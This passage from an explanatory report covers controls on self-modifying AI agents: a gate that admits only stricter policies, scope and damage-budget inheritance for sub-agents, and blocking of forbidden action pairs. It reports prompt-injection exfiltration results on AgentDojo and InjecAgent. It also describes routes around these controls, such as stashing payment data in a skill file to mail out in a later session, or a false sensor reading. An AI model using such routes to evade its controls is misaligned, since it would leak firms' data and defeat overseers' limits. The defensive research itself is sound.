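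The same models were much better at writing the policy than at applying it. The six configurations were asked to turn written rules for five device actions into the exact format, and 28 of their 30 first attempts were acceptable. The other two omitted a required condition, and the model corrected both after an error message. A firm can therefore use a model to draft a policy before any outside request arrives, then use ordinary software to apply it.

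### A gate that lets rules become stricter

A self-modifying agent could also propose changes to the policy. Edge SkillGuard accepts a change automatically only if the old policy would also have admitted every request that the new one admits. It checks this by comparing the conditions one by one. For example, it accepts a reduction in the allowed age of a reading from 30 to 15 seconds, but an increase to 120 seconds needs the owner's approval.

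Zhan and colleagues asked each of the six configurations for two changes that tightened the door policy and two that loosened it. One of the looser versions accepted signals from nearby radio beacons as evidence of the resident's presence. The models wrote all 24 changes as requested, and the gate accepted the 12 that tightened the policy and refused the 12 that loosened it. Because the gate follows fixed rules, twelve cases are stronger evidence about it than they would be about a model's judgement. It also refused 140 other loosening changes that the researchers generated systematically.

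The installed policy works somewhat like the ceiling B, because the agent cannot raise it. But Edge SkillGuard compares each change with the current policy, so the agent cannot undo restrictions it has added. If the agent wrongly removed the phone from the accepted sources, residents who relied on a phone might be unable to unlock the door until the owner intervened. In the fixed-ceiling model, by contrast, the agent could regain a permission it had given up if it met the evidence condition.

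Zhan and colleagues ran the guard on the computer that runs a smart-home testbed, but the requests went to a test inbox with no lock or other device attached. All the models were compressed to run on local hardware, and Zhan and colleagues caution that commercial models or different prompts could give different percentages.

The gate should transfer to office software if the rules have the same simple form, such as a list of approved recipients or a maximum payment. Software can check whether every item on a new list was on the old one, whatever the list controls. Two versions of a forty-line script are much harder to compare, because small edits can change its effects in many ways. A rule such as "send only what the task requires" is also hard to compare because it has no exact values.

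The gate cannot correct a bad starting policy. When Zhan and colleagues removed the two conditions on the resident's presence, the guard admitted all 24 test requests in which only those conditions were unmet. A false sensor reading or a compromised permit issuer would also get past it. The study tested proposed rule changes but did not follow an agent as it evolved, so it provides no evidence about which changes a transition envelope should allow.

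### Passing authority to sub-agents and scripts

A sub-agent should never have a permission that its parent lacks, and it should usually have far fewer permissions than its parent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* limits a sub-agent to what both the parent's authority and the subtask allow. The same rule suits scripts. When the clerk's agent runs the extraction script, the script should get only the part of the agent's active authority that it needs. When the purchasing agent runs the same script in October, the script's permissions should come from the purchasing agent's authority instead. Otherwise, the saved script could give another department the clerk's access to payment records.

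Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds limits on what a whole chain of agents may do during a session. Each agent has a scope with four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

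The child keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, but it inherits every prohibition from either scope. Further delegation cannot remove a prohibition. OpenCode also passes on prohibitions, but not the limits on what is permitted.

The system also sets six budgets at the start of a session: delegation depth, total potential damage, number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, crossings between domains, and compute use. Agents cannot negotiate these limits, which can only fall as one agent delegates to another.

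Under a damage budget, a child also has to inherit what its parent has already used, or it could reach systems that are closed to its parent. Suppose the operator gives the invoice folder a damage score of 0.1, the supplier list 0.3 and the payment system 0.7. The main agent has used 0.4 of its budget of 1.0, and the remaining 0.6 lets it reach the folder and the list but not the payment system. It then starts a sub-agent with a budget of 0.8. If the sub-agent inherits the 0.4 already used, it has 0.4 left and cannot reach the payment system either. If its count started at zero, it would have the full 0.8 and could reach the payment system.

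Muruaga proves that a child agent can't reach any resource that its parent can't, provided the child's scope is narrower, its budget is no higher and it inherits past spending. The proof covers only a single chain of agents. If an agent starts two sub-agents at once, a firm needs one shared count of spending, or both could spend the same remaining budget. The result also depends on somebody giving each resource a sensible score.

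### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Even with narrower scopes, an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to email outsiders can send them the file. Muruaga's system records the agent's actions in a session and checks each new request against them.

For the clerk's task, X could contain the pair "read payment records" and "send mail outside the firm". After the agent has read the records, the system lets it mail the finance manager but not a supplier. The action types have to be this specific, or the agent could never deliver its list.

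A forbidden pair of actions applies in either order, so an agent that first emails a supplier a harmless question cannot read the payment records for the rest of the session. The published software also supports ordered sequences, which could forbid mail to outsiders only after the agent has read the records. This history contains only the types of action, so it does not track where the records' contents go, as inherited labels would.

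Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can contain a forbidden combination, under two main conditions. X must include every dangerous combination, so the system does not protect against one that nobody thought of. The system must also decide on requests one at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent could ask to read the records while another asked to mail an outsider, and the system might approve both before either appeared in the history.

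To test the system without relying on a model's resistance to injection, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate call. On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of attempts to send data out from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to 0% in all four domains. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent.

It was less effective against single harmful actions within the agent's scope. To limit these, the user declares in advance which resources and actions the task may use. Checking actions against this declaration reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The security checks also lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

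The guarantees hold only if attackers cannot compromise the services that identify agents, make decisions, enforce them and store the records. The basic threat model covers one compromised agent or tool server at a time and excludes attacks that span sessions. That exclusion is a serious limitation for agents that save their own tools. For example, an agent could read the payment records in September and write some of the figures into a skill file, then open the file in October and mail its contents to an outsider. The October session's history would not show that the agent had read payment records, so the rule against the forbidden pair would not apply. To prevent this, the firm would have to store a label with the skill and treat opening the file as reading payment records.
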